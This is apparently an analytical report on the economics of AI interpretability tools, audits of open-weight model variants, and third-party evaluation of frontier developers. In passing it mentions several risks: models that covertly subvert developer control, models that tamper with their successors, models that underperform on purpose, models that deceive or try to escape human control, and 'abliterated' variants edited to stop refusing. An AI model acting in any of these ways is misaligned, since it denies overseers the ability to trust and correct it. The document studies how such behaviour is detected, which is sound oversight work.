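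It also matters which part of the danger a tool reduces. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that risk a disaster whenever their capabilities exceed a safety threshold, which rises over time at a speed *g* (with the companies' top speed set to 1). They can race ahead or keep pace with the threshold. In the simplest version, the disaster risk above the threshold is a constant *λ*, and two equally advanced companies both do at least as well by keeping pace if

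*λ ≥ (1 − g) · G*

where *G* is the rate at which profits grow when both race. If *G* is 10% a year and *g* is 0.5, the risk must be at least 5% a year. A tool that speeds up safety research and raises *g* to 0.7 lowers this limit to 3%, which favours restraint. A tool that makes advanced models less dangerous, and cuts *λ* from 6% to 3%, takes the risk below the original limit and favours racing. Even when both companies would do better by keeping pace, each may still race if it expects the other to.

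Gan's model of such a race assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe when three companies each use 5% of their compute for safety. Requiring all three to use 25% lowers the chance to 53.6%, while a common limit on the speed of research lowers it to 4.1%. The extra safety compute has a small effect partly because safety research has diminishing returns in the model, so five times the compute produces knowledge only about 1.6 times as fast. These numbers depend on the assumed scenario. A tool that gets more knowledge from the same compute would help offset the diminishing returns, but it would not remove the reward for arriving first.

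### Spending only on the actions that matter

A developer can more easily afford expensive checks if only a few actions need them. If a check makes an action 100 times as expensive but applies to one action in a thousand, total costs rise by about 10%.

Anthropic's explainer shows how this could work for interpretability. By the earlier estimates, reading a 10,000-token transcript in full costs $5, while the average agent run in Kapoor and colleagues' tests cost $1.84. Reading every run at that price would raise costs by 272%. Reading one run in a hundred would raise them by 2.7%, which a competitive company could absorb.

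The difficulty is knowing which runs to read. Suppose one run in a thousand is dangerous, and a cheap filter selects 1% of all runs, including 80% of the dangerous ones. A developer with a million runs would read 10,000 transcripts for $50,000, but 200 of the 1,000 dangerous runs would go unread, and a better explainer cannot help with those. The filter is also most likely to miss harmful actions that look routine, and a model that hides its aims has a reason to choose such actions.

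A probe could serve as a cheap filter, but only for dangers that the developer can already name and collect examples of.

Another option is to arrange the work so that dangerous actions are few and easy to recognise. Companies already do this when they give only a few employees access to the bank account and make everyone else submit a request. A developer could similarly let its AI agents change training code or model parameters only through a small number of closely monitored agents. It would then need to make sure that the other agents can't make these changes any other way.

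Selective reading lowers only the per-use cost. The developer still has to fit the tool to each model and validate it, even to read a single transcript. In the example of the fast developer, the per-model cost decided the outcome, so reading fewer transcripts would make little difference.

### Developers' reasons, targets and spending

Whether a lower price leads to more checking also depends on why a developer adopts safety measures. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguishes between improving safety technology, so that each sacrifice yields more safety, and persuading a developer to sacrifice more. Cheaper tools help if the developer picks the measures that reduce the most risk for their cost. This can happen when its leaders are concerned about the risks, or when employees who understand the risks negotiate for specific measures.

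If the pressure comes from people who know less about the risks, the developer has a reason to choose whatever satisfies them. Redwood Research warns that effort can then go into safety theatre. Interpretability is vulnerable to this because a fluent explanation of a model's "thoughts" impresses an audience whether or not it is true. The developer might then choose a cheap explainer over a less impressive test that finds more faults.

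Amodei cites safety as well as commercial advantage as reasons for pursuing interpretability. In April 2025, he wrote that deploying extremely capable systems without understanding how they work would be "basically unacceptable". He set Anthropic a goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and said the company was also investing in interpretability startups. Published results, such as those from AuditBench, are far from that goal.

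The essay gives no budget or staff numbers, so it is hard to tell how large Anthropic's commitment is compared with its spending on new models. Published research is an imperfect substitute. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney and Guest, 2024) compares the leading companies by the number of papers they had published in each area of safety research, but a paper count omits internal work and is a poor measure of cost. Google DeepMind's figure for the compute used for the first Gemma Scope is more direct, but it excludes the researchers' salaries.

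## Auditing open-weight models and their many variants

A company that sells a model can weigh the price of an audit against what a fault would cost it. Most open-weight variants are not sold by a company. Anyone can publish one, and few publishers earn enough from their variants to pay for an audit. But the variants are derived from a small number of base models with public parameters, so a shared tool could serve more models here than anywhere else.

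### Three million models and their ancestors

Hugging Face runs the largest public repository of AI models. It held over three million models at the end of November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's autumn figures. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* reports that the repository grew by 530,000 models in the first seven months of the year, or about 2,500 a day.

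Many open-weight models are derived models, which start from another model's parameters. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) lists three ways of making one: further training, quantization, and merging, which combines the parameters of several models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct descendants, 13 were quantized and 5 were fine-tuned.

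A few model families dominate the derived models on Hugging Face. In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models had 151,448 and Google's had 82,506, according to Hugging Face's summer report, which Constellation Research quotes. The same report implies about 32,000 for Meta's Llama. Qwen gained another 180 to 210 a day and had passed 170,000 by the end of November. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reports that Alibaba claims more than 300,000. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* points out that this is about twice Hugging Face's count, though Alibaba also distributes models on its own platform. Even on the lower count, the 460 or so models Alibaba has released have an average of about 330 derived models each.

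Lambert and Brand (2026) treat about 1,500 mainline models as the foundation of the open ecosystem. Building tools for that many models would be a large project but at least conceivable.

Use is even more concentrated than ancestry. According to theCUBE Research, 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, and 1.5% of them account for 99.2% of all downloads. This helps an auditor decide where to start, but funding is difficult because a model with 200 downloads is unlikely to earn enough to pay for even one day of expert work.

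### Few variants get a safety check

In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) say that systematic audits of public fine-tuned models are uncommon, and their own audit covered only a small share of the models they found. They started with about 2,700 models derived from four small base models and used a keyword filter to narrow these to about 1,300. They then had a language model score each model's documentation and chose from the best documented. The main tests covered 14 models, including two official chat models used as the baseline. Because the selection favoured good documentation, the results may not hold for the other models.

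Each model answered prompts from 15 public benchmarks. The table shows how many points each version of Llama-3.2-1B lost compared with Meta's chat version, on a scale where higher scores are safer. A negative number means the version was safer than Meta's.

| Version | Loss on harmful requests | Loss on cyber misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before chat training | 17.5 | 34.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | 14.2 | 29.9 |
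| Instruct-v2-FC | 5.7 | −4.3 |
| code-instruct | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| CyberXP_Agent | 2.0 | −16.2 |
| Abliterated | 1.9 | −0.7 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | −6.2 | −11.6 |
| Mean | 4.9 | 4.8 |

Two models produce most of the average loss, and one of them is the base model, which never had the chat version's safety training. Excluding the base model, the mean loss falls to 3.1 points for harmful requests and 0.6 for cyber misuse. So the typical variant in this group was only slightly less safe than Meta's version, but one was much less safe. Names are a poor guide to which variants are unsafe. The model labeled "abliterated", the usual term for a model edited to stop refusing, lost only 1.9 points.

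Each variant needs its own test, even when the auditor knows the base model well and knows how the publisher fine-tuned it. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared 150 fine-tuned checkpoints of two base models. Safety scores differed, often substantially, between models trained with the same data and settings but different random seeds.

Han and Takahashi also tested a remedy that they had to build only once per base model. They compared the chat model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, extracted a direction that separates them, and turned it into a small parameter patch that users can attach to any variant of the same base model and later remove. On the Llama variants, the patch raised the score for harmful requests by about 8.5 points, more than the 4.9 they had lost. It recovered only 55% of the loss on the overall score, which also covers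 general ability and needless refusals. On the Qwen variants it recovered 36%, and gains in safety came with larger losses on those other measures. These results suggest that a direction found in the base model still represents roughly the same thing in many of its variants, which is what a shared probe requires.

The usefulness of an audit also depends on timing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outsiders found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, because it does not control the copies. A finding about an open-weight model can only warn people who read it, so it is most useful in the first days after the model is published. It is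 of little use for the thousands of variants whose publishers openly removed the safeguards, since everyone who downloads those already knows. Audits are more useful for variants that changed by accident or whose publishers are hiding something.

### Who has built tools for which models

Alibaba published the largest recent set of tools, *Qwen-Scope*, in May 2026. It contains 14 groups of SAEs for seven Qwen models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters, and each group covers every layer of its model. Two of the models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. This design is common among the largest open-weight models. The table lists *Qwen-Scope* with other public tools.

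| Base models | Builder | Tools | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, five sizes up to 27B | Google DeepMind | SAEs and transcoders | All |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, seven models up to 35B | Alibaba | SAEs | All |
| Llama 3.1 8B | OpenMOSS group, Fudan University (Llama Scope) | SAEs and transcoders | All |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | Goodfire | SAEs | One each |
| Qwen3, four sizes up to 32B | Adam Karvonen | SAEs | One each |
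| Olmo 3 32B | Bartosz Cywiński | SAE | One |
| Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B | Anthropic | Natural language autoencoders | One each |

Neuronpedia is a shared platform for this work. It hosts the two explainers from Anthropic, accepts tools from volunteers, and lets anyone download the labels and example passages for the SAEs on its site.

Labels cover much less than the SAEs do. *Qwen-Scope* contains about 37 million features, based on its published widths and layer counts. In May 2026, Neuronpedia announced labelled features for one layer in each of three *Qwen-Scope* models. If each layer has one dictionary, that is about 180,000 features, or half a percent of the total. Writing and checking labels for all 37 million would cost about $480,000 at the Llama prices from the earlier estimates.

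Six of the seven sets of SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* are for base versions, but *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that chat versions are closer to real deployment. That paper fills part of this gap with SAEs for Qwen3 chat models. Outsiders can reproduce them because they were trained on public text, whereas Alibaba trained its SAEs on private data.

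None of the tools in the table covers the largest open-weight models of late 2026. According to theCUBE Research, the largest Chinese release in each of the first seven months of the year had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. The largest model in the table has 70 billion. Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, trained SAEs for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and Casper and colleagues cite its work as an example of outside research that open release makes possible. So size does not rule out such tools, but it makes them expensive. At one byte per parameter, a model with 2.78 trillion parameters needs 35 H100 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its weights. Those processors cost $70 an hour at the $2 rate used so far, whereas an 8-billion-parameter model fits on one.

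Download counts understate how serious this gap is. Models above 100 billion parameters account for only about 1% of downloads, but most people use such models through hosted services, which the counts leave out. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights in August.

Tools built for a large Chinese model could also work on models from other countries. Most of the American open-weight models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, quantized or otherwise adapted versions of Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*.

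Smaller models also lack coverage, because interpretability tools lag behind releases. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August, became popular on Hugging Face faster than any previous model. *Qwen-Scope*, released three months earlier, covers only the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series.

### Why developers give the tools away

Alibaba had already used its SAEs to improve training. In some fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B, 0.81% of the responses that should have contained no Chinese switched into it. Alibaba's researchers found the features that become active before a switch and penalized their activation during training, which cut the rate to 0.22%. For Qwen3-8B, the rate fell less, from 0.96% to 0.66%. The researchers also used features to find gaps in their safety training data. Filling these gaps with 4,000 synthetic examples gave a safety score of 77.75, compared with 72 for the same number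 written without using the features.

Once Alibaba had paid for tools to improve its own models, publishing them cost little. *Qwen-Scope* states that the release is meant to support research on Qwen models and find new uses for the features. When outsiders discover a fault or a new application, Alibaba benefits without paying for the research.

The release also fits Alibaba's business. Alibaba sells access to the models through its cloud service, and Rai describes a cycle in which developers adopt a model family and build variants, which attract more users. Free tools give developers another reason to choose Qwen over Llama.

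Goodfire is promoting Ember, the interpretability service that runs its SAEs for Llama. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* ends by inviting readers who want similar work on their own models to get in touch. Anthropic doesn't publish explainers for Claude, but it does for Google's and Meta's models, so outsiders can still test and improve the method. Neuronpedia, for example, has asked volunteers for reliable tests of these explainers that are hard to game.

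All these motives favour popular base models of moderate size. None of them is a reason to test the tools on thousands of other people's variants, which an audit requires.

### A thousand variants of one model

Suppose an auditor wants to examine 1,000 variants of an 8-billion-parameter model with an Activation Oracle, the explainer that answers questions about activations. Training one took Karvonen and colleagues 10 hours on an H100. A separate oracle for each variant would take 10,000 hours, while a single oracle for the base model takes 10. The estimate below also assumes:

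- Processor time costs $2 an hour, as before.
- Loading each variant, running the test prompts and reading the activations takes six minutes.
- The auditor keeps each variant for a year. A model of this size takes up 16 gigabytes, and storage costs $0.02 per gigabyte per month.
- Each separate oracle takes up another 16 gigabytes.
- The oracle flags 5% of the variants, and an expert spends 20 hours on each at $100 an hour.

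| | 1,000 separate oracles | One shared oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Training | $20,000 | $20 |
| Readings | $200 | $200 |
| Storage | $7,680 | $3,844 |
| Expert review | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | $127,880 | $104,064 |

Sharing an oracle cuts the training cost by 99.9% but the total cost by only 19%. If the shared oracle fits the variants less well and wrongly flags 12 more of them, the extra review costs $24,000, which cancels the saving. An auditor should therefore compare false alarms before choosing the shared oracle for its price.

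The case for sharing is much stronger for expensive explainers. If we scale down the earlier estimate for Gemma 3 27B, the main training stage of a natural language autoencoder for an 8-billion-parameter model would cost about $340. Training one for each of 1,000 variants would cost about $340,000, more than three times the cost of the expert review.

The estimate leaves out validation. Planting flaws in one base model and testing the oracle on them would add $10,000, using the figure assumed earlier. If the result did not carry over to the variants and the auditor had to repeat the work for even 3 of them, the extra $30,000 would exceed the savings from sharing.

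### Scanning a whole repository

Computing costs would not be the obstacle to scanning thousands of models. The refusal score that Huang and colleagues developed for variants of Llama-3.1-8B takes about 90 seconds per model, so scoring 1,000 variants would take 25 hours and cost about $50. Their behavioural test would cost about $320 for the same number. The $270 saved would pay for less than three hours of expert time.

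A large scan is expensive because experts have to investigate the alarms. If a scanner flagged 5% of the 2.96 million models that Hugging Face hosted in August, investigating the 148,000 alarms would cost $296 million. Scanning only the 1.5% of models that account for nearly all downloads would leave 44,400 models and 2,220 alarms, which would cost $4.4 million to investigate. A repository could lower this cost further by publishing the scores as unconfirmed warnings and sending only the worst cases to experts, but many harmless models would then carry warnings.

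Ranking by downloads has its own weaknesses. Many of the most downloaded models don't write text. For example, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which had about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, converts text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, so questions about hidden motives hardly apply to it. But a model with 50 downloads might run inside a hospital or a bank. The repository's operator cannot see this, but the organisation that deploys the model can. That organisation also bears some of the risk, so it is more likely than the publisher to pay for a check. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 26% named security, privacy or compliance as a challenge with open models, and 18% named the difficulty of evaluating or comparing them.

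### Where a shared tool stops working

An auditor first has to identify which base model's tool to use. Hugging Face relies on publishers to tag each model's ancestry. Laufer and colleagues found that only 67% of models had a model card, the page that documents a model, and that cards tend to get shorter from one generation to the next. If the tag is missing, the auditor doesn't know which tool to use. A wrong tag is worse, because a tool for an unrelated model of the same width still produces readings.

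Auditors can check a model's ancestry without the publisher's help. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method for identifying which of several candidates a model descends from. In a typical test, the candidates are the model's parent, its grandparent and eight unrelated models. The researchers took the correct answers from publishers' tags, so the tests cover only models with documented ancestry. With open weights, an auditor can also compare the parameters directly, since light fine-tuning leaves most of them close to their original values.

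There may be no single right interpretability tool for a merged model. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses a dataset with 3.02 million recorded links between parents and children but only 1.86 million models, so some models must have several recorded parents. If all the parents come from the same base model, the tool built for that base model is the obvious one to try. If they come from different fine-tuned versions, the merged model may combine their behaviours in ways that none of the parents showed, so finding no problems in the parents does not rule out problems in the merged model.

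Quantized copies are a larger group and may be easier to audit, since quantization aims to preserve what the model does. But neither of the studies of compressed models described earlier tested quantization, which produces most direct descendants if the Granite family is typical. theCUBE Research advises companies to test quantized versions separately because their behaviour and security may differ from the original's. A study that applied existing SAEs and explainers to a few hundred quantized models could show whether the auditor can skip most of them. Skipping them would reduce the number of models to examine more than any cheaper tool would.

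Some variants, especially those fine-tuned several times, have changed too much for the base model's tools to work on them. An auditor can measure how well the base model's dictionary reconstructs each variant's activations, and use a new tool or behavioural tests on variants that score below a threshold. Because the score is an average, it can miss a variant that differs only on rare inputs.

Publishers with something to hide can also run a public scanner on their own model before release and keep changing the model until it passes. Han and Takahashi do not claim that their patch would withstand deliberate attempts to work around it. Auditors can keep some of their prompts, questions and probes private and change them regularly, but other auditors cannot reuse what stays private, so each has to develop that part of the tool for itself.

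## The market for third-party audits

Anyone with the hardware can examine an open-weight model, but examining a closed one requires the developer's permission. The developer therefore chooses its own auditor, sets the terms, and may also supply money, computing power or office space. The customers, insurers and members of the public who rely on the result usually have no say in the contract.

### What auditors offer

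The most established service is the model evaluation, in which an outside team tests one model, usually shortly before its release. OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4. Their tests of GPT-5 included deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. Suppliers include METR, SecureBio and Apollo Research, which specialises in testing whether models covertly work against their developers. The British and American governments also run testing institutes.

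An organisation-level audit also covers the company's practices, such as how it monitors its own AI agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning.

Embedded assessors work inside the developer's offices with some of its internal tools. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model come too late, because a misaligned model could do damage inside the company before then, for example by tampering with its successor. Commercial firms are also entering this market. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator alongside METR and SecureBio.

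Insurers could also ask for a certificate before covering AI risks. The AI Underwriting Company has proposed a standard for this, and Brundage and colleagues cite it as an example of how insurers could offer better terms to businesses that use audited models.

### Prices and budgets

Most audit fees are secret. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators typically work under confidential contracts, whose terms regulators and the public rarely see. Evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding.

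Some evaluators take no fee. Transluce, a nonprofit, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that neither it nor its staff will accept payment for six weeks of work, though OpenAI will cover computing, devices and workspace. Gyges (2026) reports in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR also refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models. METR has about 35 employees, and its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

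Staff time gives a rough idea of what an audit costs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. At 160 hours a month each, the team will work 3,840 hours, which would cost $384,000 before overheads at the $100 an hour used so far. At the same rate, six people working full-time for a year would cost $1.15 million. METR's 35 employees would cost $6.7 million a year, so the RAND grant would pay them for about 18 months.

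Most interpretability tools cost much less than the Apollo team's time. By the earlier estimates, the main training stage of a natural language autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B costs about $1,150, or 0.3% as much. But the compute for a full suite of dictionaries like the first Gemma Scope would cost about $360,000, nearly as much as the team's time.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much readers can rely on an audit. The lead author works at AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. Other authors work for organisations that could supply audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have experience of auditing and a stake in a larger market.

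| Level | Time | Access | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs of several versions, with safety filters on or off; written reasoning; token probabilities; some internal documents | Possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to model internals; samples of training data and logs; records of computing use; interviews across the company | Expected by mid-2026 |
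| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; detailed logs; authority to examine any concern | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance | Not yet feasible |

The expertise needed also rises with each level. At AAL-1, auditors must be able to test for dangerous capabilities, try to break the safeguards and review the company's documents. At AAL-2, they also repeat some of the developer's evaluations, look for models that underperform on purpose and check that the model they examined is the one in use. An AAL-3 audit has a lead auditor and many specialist subcontractors, and an AAL-4 team must be able to detect whether a company is actively trying to deceive it.

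Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. METR received the unredacted report and an internal critique of it, and interviewed key employees.

Most of the tools described so far need activations, so an auditor at AAL-1, who sees outputs and token probabilities, cannot run them. Demand for interpretability in audits therefore depends on developers agreeing to AAL-2 or above.

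The level does not determine how often an auditor must repeat the work. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so each audit should state the conditions under which those conclusions hold. They suggest periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, and new reviews after major releases or incidents. On that basis, an auditor's costs would recur roughly as follows.

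| Cost | When it recurs |
|---|---|
| Private tests and methods | When they leak or become too easy |
| Security of the auditor's own systems | Continuous upkeep, whoever the client is |
| Contract, vetting and secure workspace | For each developer |
| Interviews and governance records | For each developer, with periodic updates |
| Capability tests and attempts to break safeguards | For each major version |
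| Fitting and validating interpretability tools | For each model, unless the tool transfers |
| Confirming which model is in use | After each change to the deployed system |

Frequent releases spread the cost of vetting and interviews over more models. They also multiply the cost of tests and validation, so a developer on Google's autumn schedule would be expensive to audit even after the vetting and interviews were done.

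### The agreements of late 2026

In September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised the same. The two companies have kept these promises to different degrees.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes an arrangement Anthropic announced in October. Six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions within categories of sensitive information set in advance, but it decides what falls into those categories.

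These terms are better for METR than the earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed the review altogether, though it neither did so nor redacted anything. Anthropic did, however, use its right to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment contains METR's main conclusions in full, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, so readers know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

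OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman's pledge, and Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Each assessor has a limited task:

- Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice. It will publish two reports.
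- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It sets its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce is reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. It has access to a handful of models.
- Goodfire will use its own platform to analyse what happens inside models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

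OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides on each request for further access. It can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

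OpenAI also has some control over when findings are published. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists disclosure periods among its protocols. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. It is more harmful if customers keep using a faulty model. With a release every two weeks, a report could also appear after the model it covers is gone.

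Some terms limit OpenAI's control. Both Apollo and Transluce can explain publicly how restrictions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also report which access requests OpenAI refused and give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

### How tools affect the number of suppliers

An auditor that needs an expensive tool has to earn back its cost. If suppliers share the market equally, and together earn a yearly margin *M* after paying their staff, the market has room for at most

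*n = M / F*

suppliers, where *F* is what each spends on tools per year. With invented figures of $3 million for *M* and $1 million for *F*, there is room for three. If a university or developer publishes the tool and each supplier spends only $100,000 on testing and adapting it, there is room for 30.

The number of experts then limits how many audits can run. If only 60 people in the world can do this work and each audit takes six of them, at most ten audits can run at once, however cheap the tools are. METR's size suggests that this limit is close. Sending six people to each of the four companies in its risk report would take 24 of its 35 employees, and Gyges doubts that more than a small fraction of those employees work directly on model evaluations.

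Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors hire subcontractors or form consortia when they lack a particular skill. An interpretability company could then maintain one tool and sell its readings to several lead auditors. This would spread the tool's fixed cost across competing auditors, but all their audits would share its blind spots.

A tool with a single owner can also become a bottleneck. If Goodfire's platform were the only one adapted to OpenAI's models, a new auditor would have to build its own or pay Goodfire. A developer could also buy the tool's owner and shut out its rivals. Mowshowitz cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. That is far more than an auditor could earn from pilots of the current size, so the price probably reflects the value of Goodfire's technology and staff for building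 models.

Published tools make it easier for auditors to enter the market and for others to repeat a finding. But as with open-weight models, each auditor still has to pay for its own private tests.

### The cost of secure access

Even with a free tool, an auditor needs the model's activations, and the developer of a closed model has good reasons not to share them outside the company. Someone with enough of them could learn about the model, and the volume of data is also a problem. Google DeepMind stored 110 petabytes for its second suite of dictionaries. The auditor therefore has to work on the developer's premises or through a secure connection.

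Auditors also need to protect the material they take from developers. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes that they obtained nothing sensitive, but it increased its spending on security. A new auditor has to pay for such protection before a developer will trust it with a model, so entering the market costs more than the price of the tools.

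Setting up access is a cost per developer. If it costs *S* and the auditor examines *n* versions, each version costs

*S/n + a + w*

where *a* is the cost of fitting the tool and *w* that of the expert work. The table assumes that *S* is $200,000, *a* is $20,000 and *w* is $100,000.

| | Cost per version |
|---|---|
| Access for 4 versions | $170,000 |
| Access for 4 versions, with a tool that costs nothing to fit | $150,000 |
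| Access for 16 versions | $132,500 |

In this example, keeping the auditor longer saves more than making the tool free. Short pilots are an expensive way to buy audits because the auditor leaves soon after finishing the set-up. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their six-week pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, which could reuse some of the pilot's arrangements.

The developer could instead run the tool itself and give the auditor the readings. This removes most of the access cost, but the auditor then relies on evidence from the company it is auditing.

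### Conflicts of interest

An auditor that reports a serious fault may lose the client. Suppose an unfavourable report raises the chance of losing a client by *q*, and the client's future business is worth *V*. If the auditor hides the fault, there is a chance *d* that someone finds out, and the scandal costs it all of its *k* equally valuable clients. Honesty pays if *d·k·V* is greater than *q·V*, or

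*d > q / k*

If *q* is 50%, an auditor with 100 clients has a reason to be honest as long as the chance of exposure is above 0.5%. With four clients, the chance has to be above 12.5%. There are only a few frontier developers, while accounting firms can have thousands of clients. Even so, Brundage and colleagues blame accounting failures such as Enron partly on auditors that earned most of their revenue from a few large clients.

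The chance of exposure may also be low in AI audits, because outsiders are unlikely to spot an omission when the evidence is confidential and the method is new. This is especially true of interpretability, where two competent teams could disagree in good faith about what a feature means.

An evaluator that refuses a fee still has a conflict of interest, because it loses much of its purpose if it loses access. For this reason and several others, Gyges argues that METR is not independent of Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also traces the RAND money to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder whose main backers have invested in Anthropic, and notes that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

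In May 2026, METR nevertheless publicly criticised Anthropic, concluding that the company's evidence did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low (METR, 2026). Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the claim because of evidence that had appeared since. METR was willing to publish criticism of a weak argument, but a finding that could stop a profitable release would test that willingness more.

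Brundage and colleagues propose several remedies, which act on different parts of the inequality. Standard terms of engagement would lower *q* by stopping companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A supervisory body for auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms, would raise the chance of exposure and could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation. They also want auditors to disclose financial relationships, and staff to wait before moving between auditors and developers.

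Their paper also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. For example, developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign the auditors. The money would still come from the industry, but no developer could punish an auditor by withholding it. To protect unpaid evaluators, the body would also have to guarantee their access. Anthropic aims to propose, by 15 December 2026, how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators.

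A developer that owns the interpretability tool may know which faults the tool misses, and it can choose the layer, the training text and the labels. Even an honest developer will tend to look where its researchers expect trouble. An auditor can check such a tool by planting faults without telling the developer what they are, but the auditor needs permission to train copies of the model. Outside tools are another safeguard. Goodfire will use its own platform, and Transluce can use some of its own tools and tests, though OpenAI has still selected the models they study.

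### Demand without a mandate

Brundage and colleagues argue that audits benefit the people who buy, insure and finance AI. Customers could rely on one shared assessment instead of each doing their own. Insurers would get data for setting prices, and careful developers could prove that they are careful.

An audit pays for itself if it saves the developer more on insurance than it costs. If it costs $384,000, as the Apollo team's time would, and earns a 10% discount, the developer's premiums must be at least $3.84 million a year. Businesses that build on the model could get discounts too. If 1,000 of them each pay $20,000 in premiums and get 5% off, they save $1 million in total, which would cover the audit. But each business saves only $1,000 and gets the discount whether or not it helps pay for the audit, so the developer has to pay and recover the money through its prices.

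Insurance is also a poor fit for the faults that interpretability is meant to find. If a policy pays out at most $50 million, the insurer has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $50 million or $5 billion. It will want audits of common, moderately expensive failures, such as leaked data or bad advice, which behavioural tests can often detect. Some insurers exclude harm from AI.

A certificate is useful to customers and investors only if it is hard to get for an unsafe model. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies also rarely make safety claims precise enough to verify. If customers and investors cannot tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, developers have a reason to buy the cheaper one.

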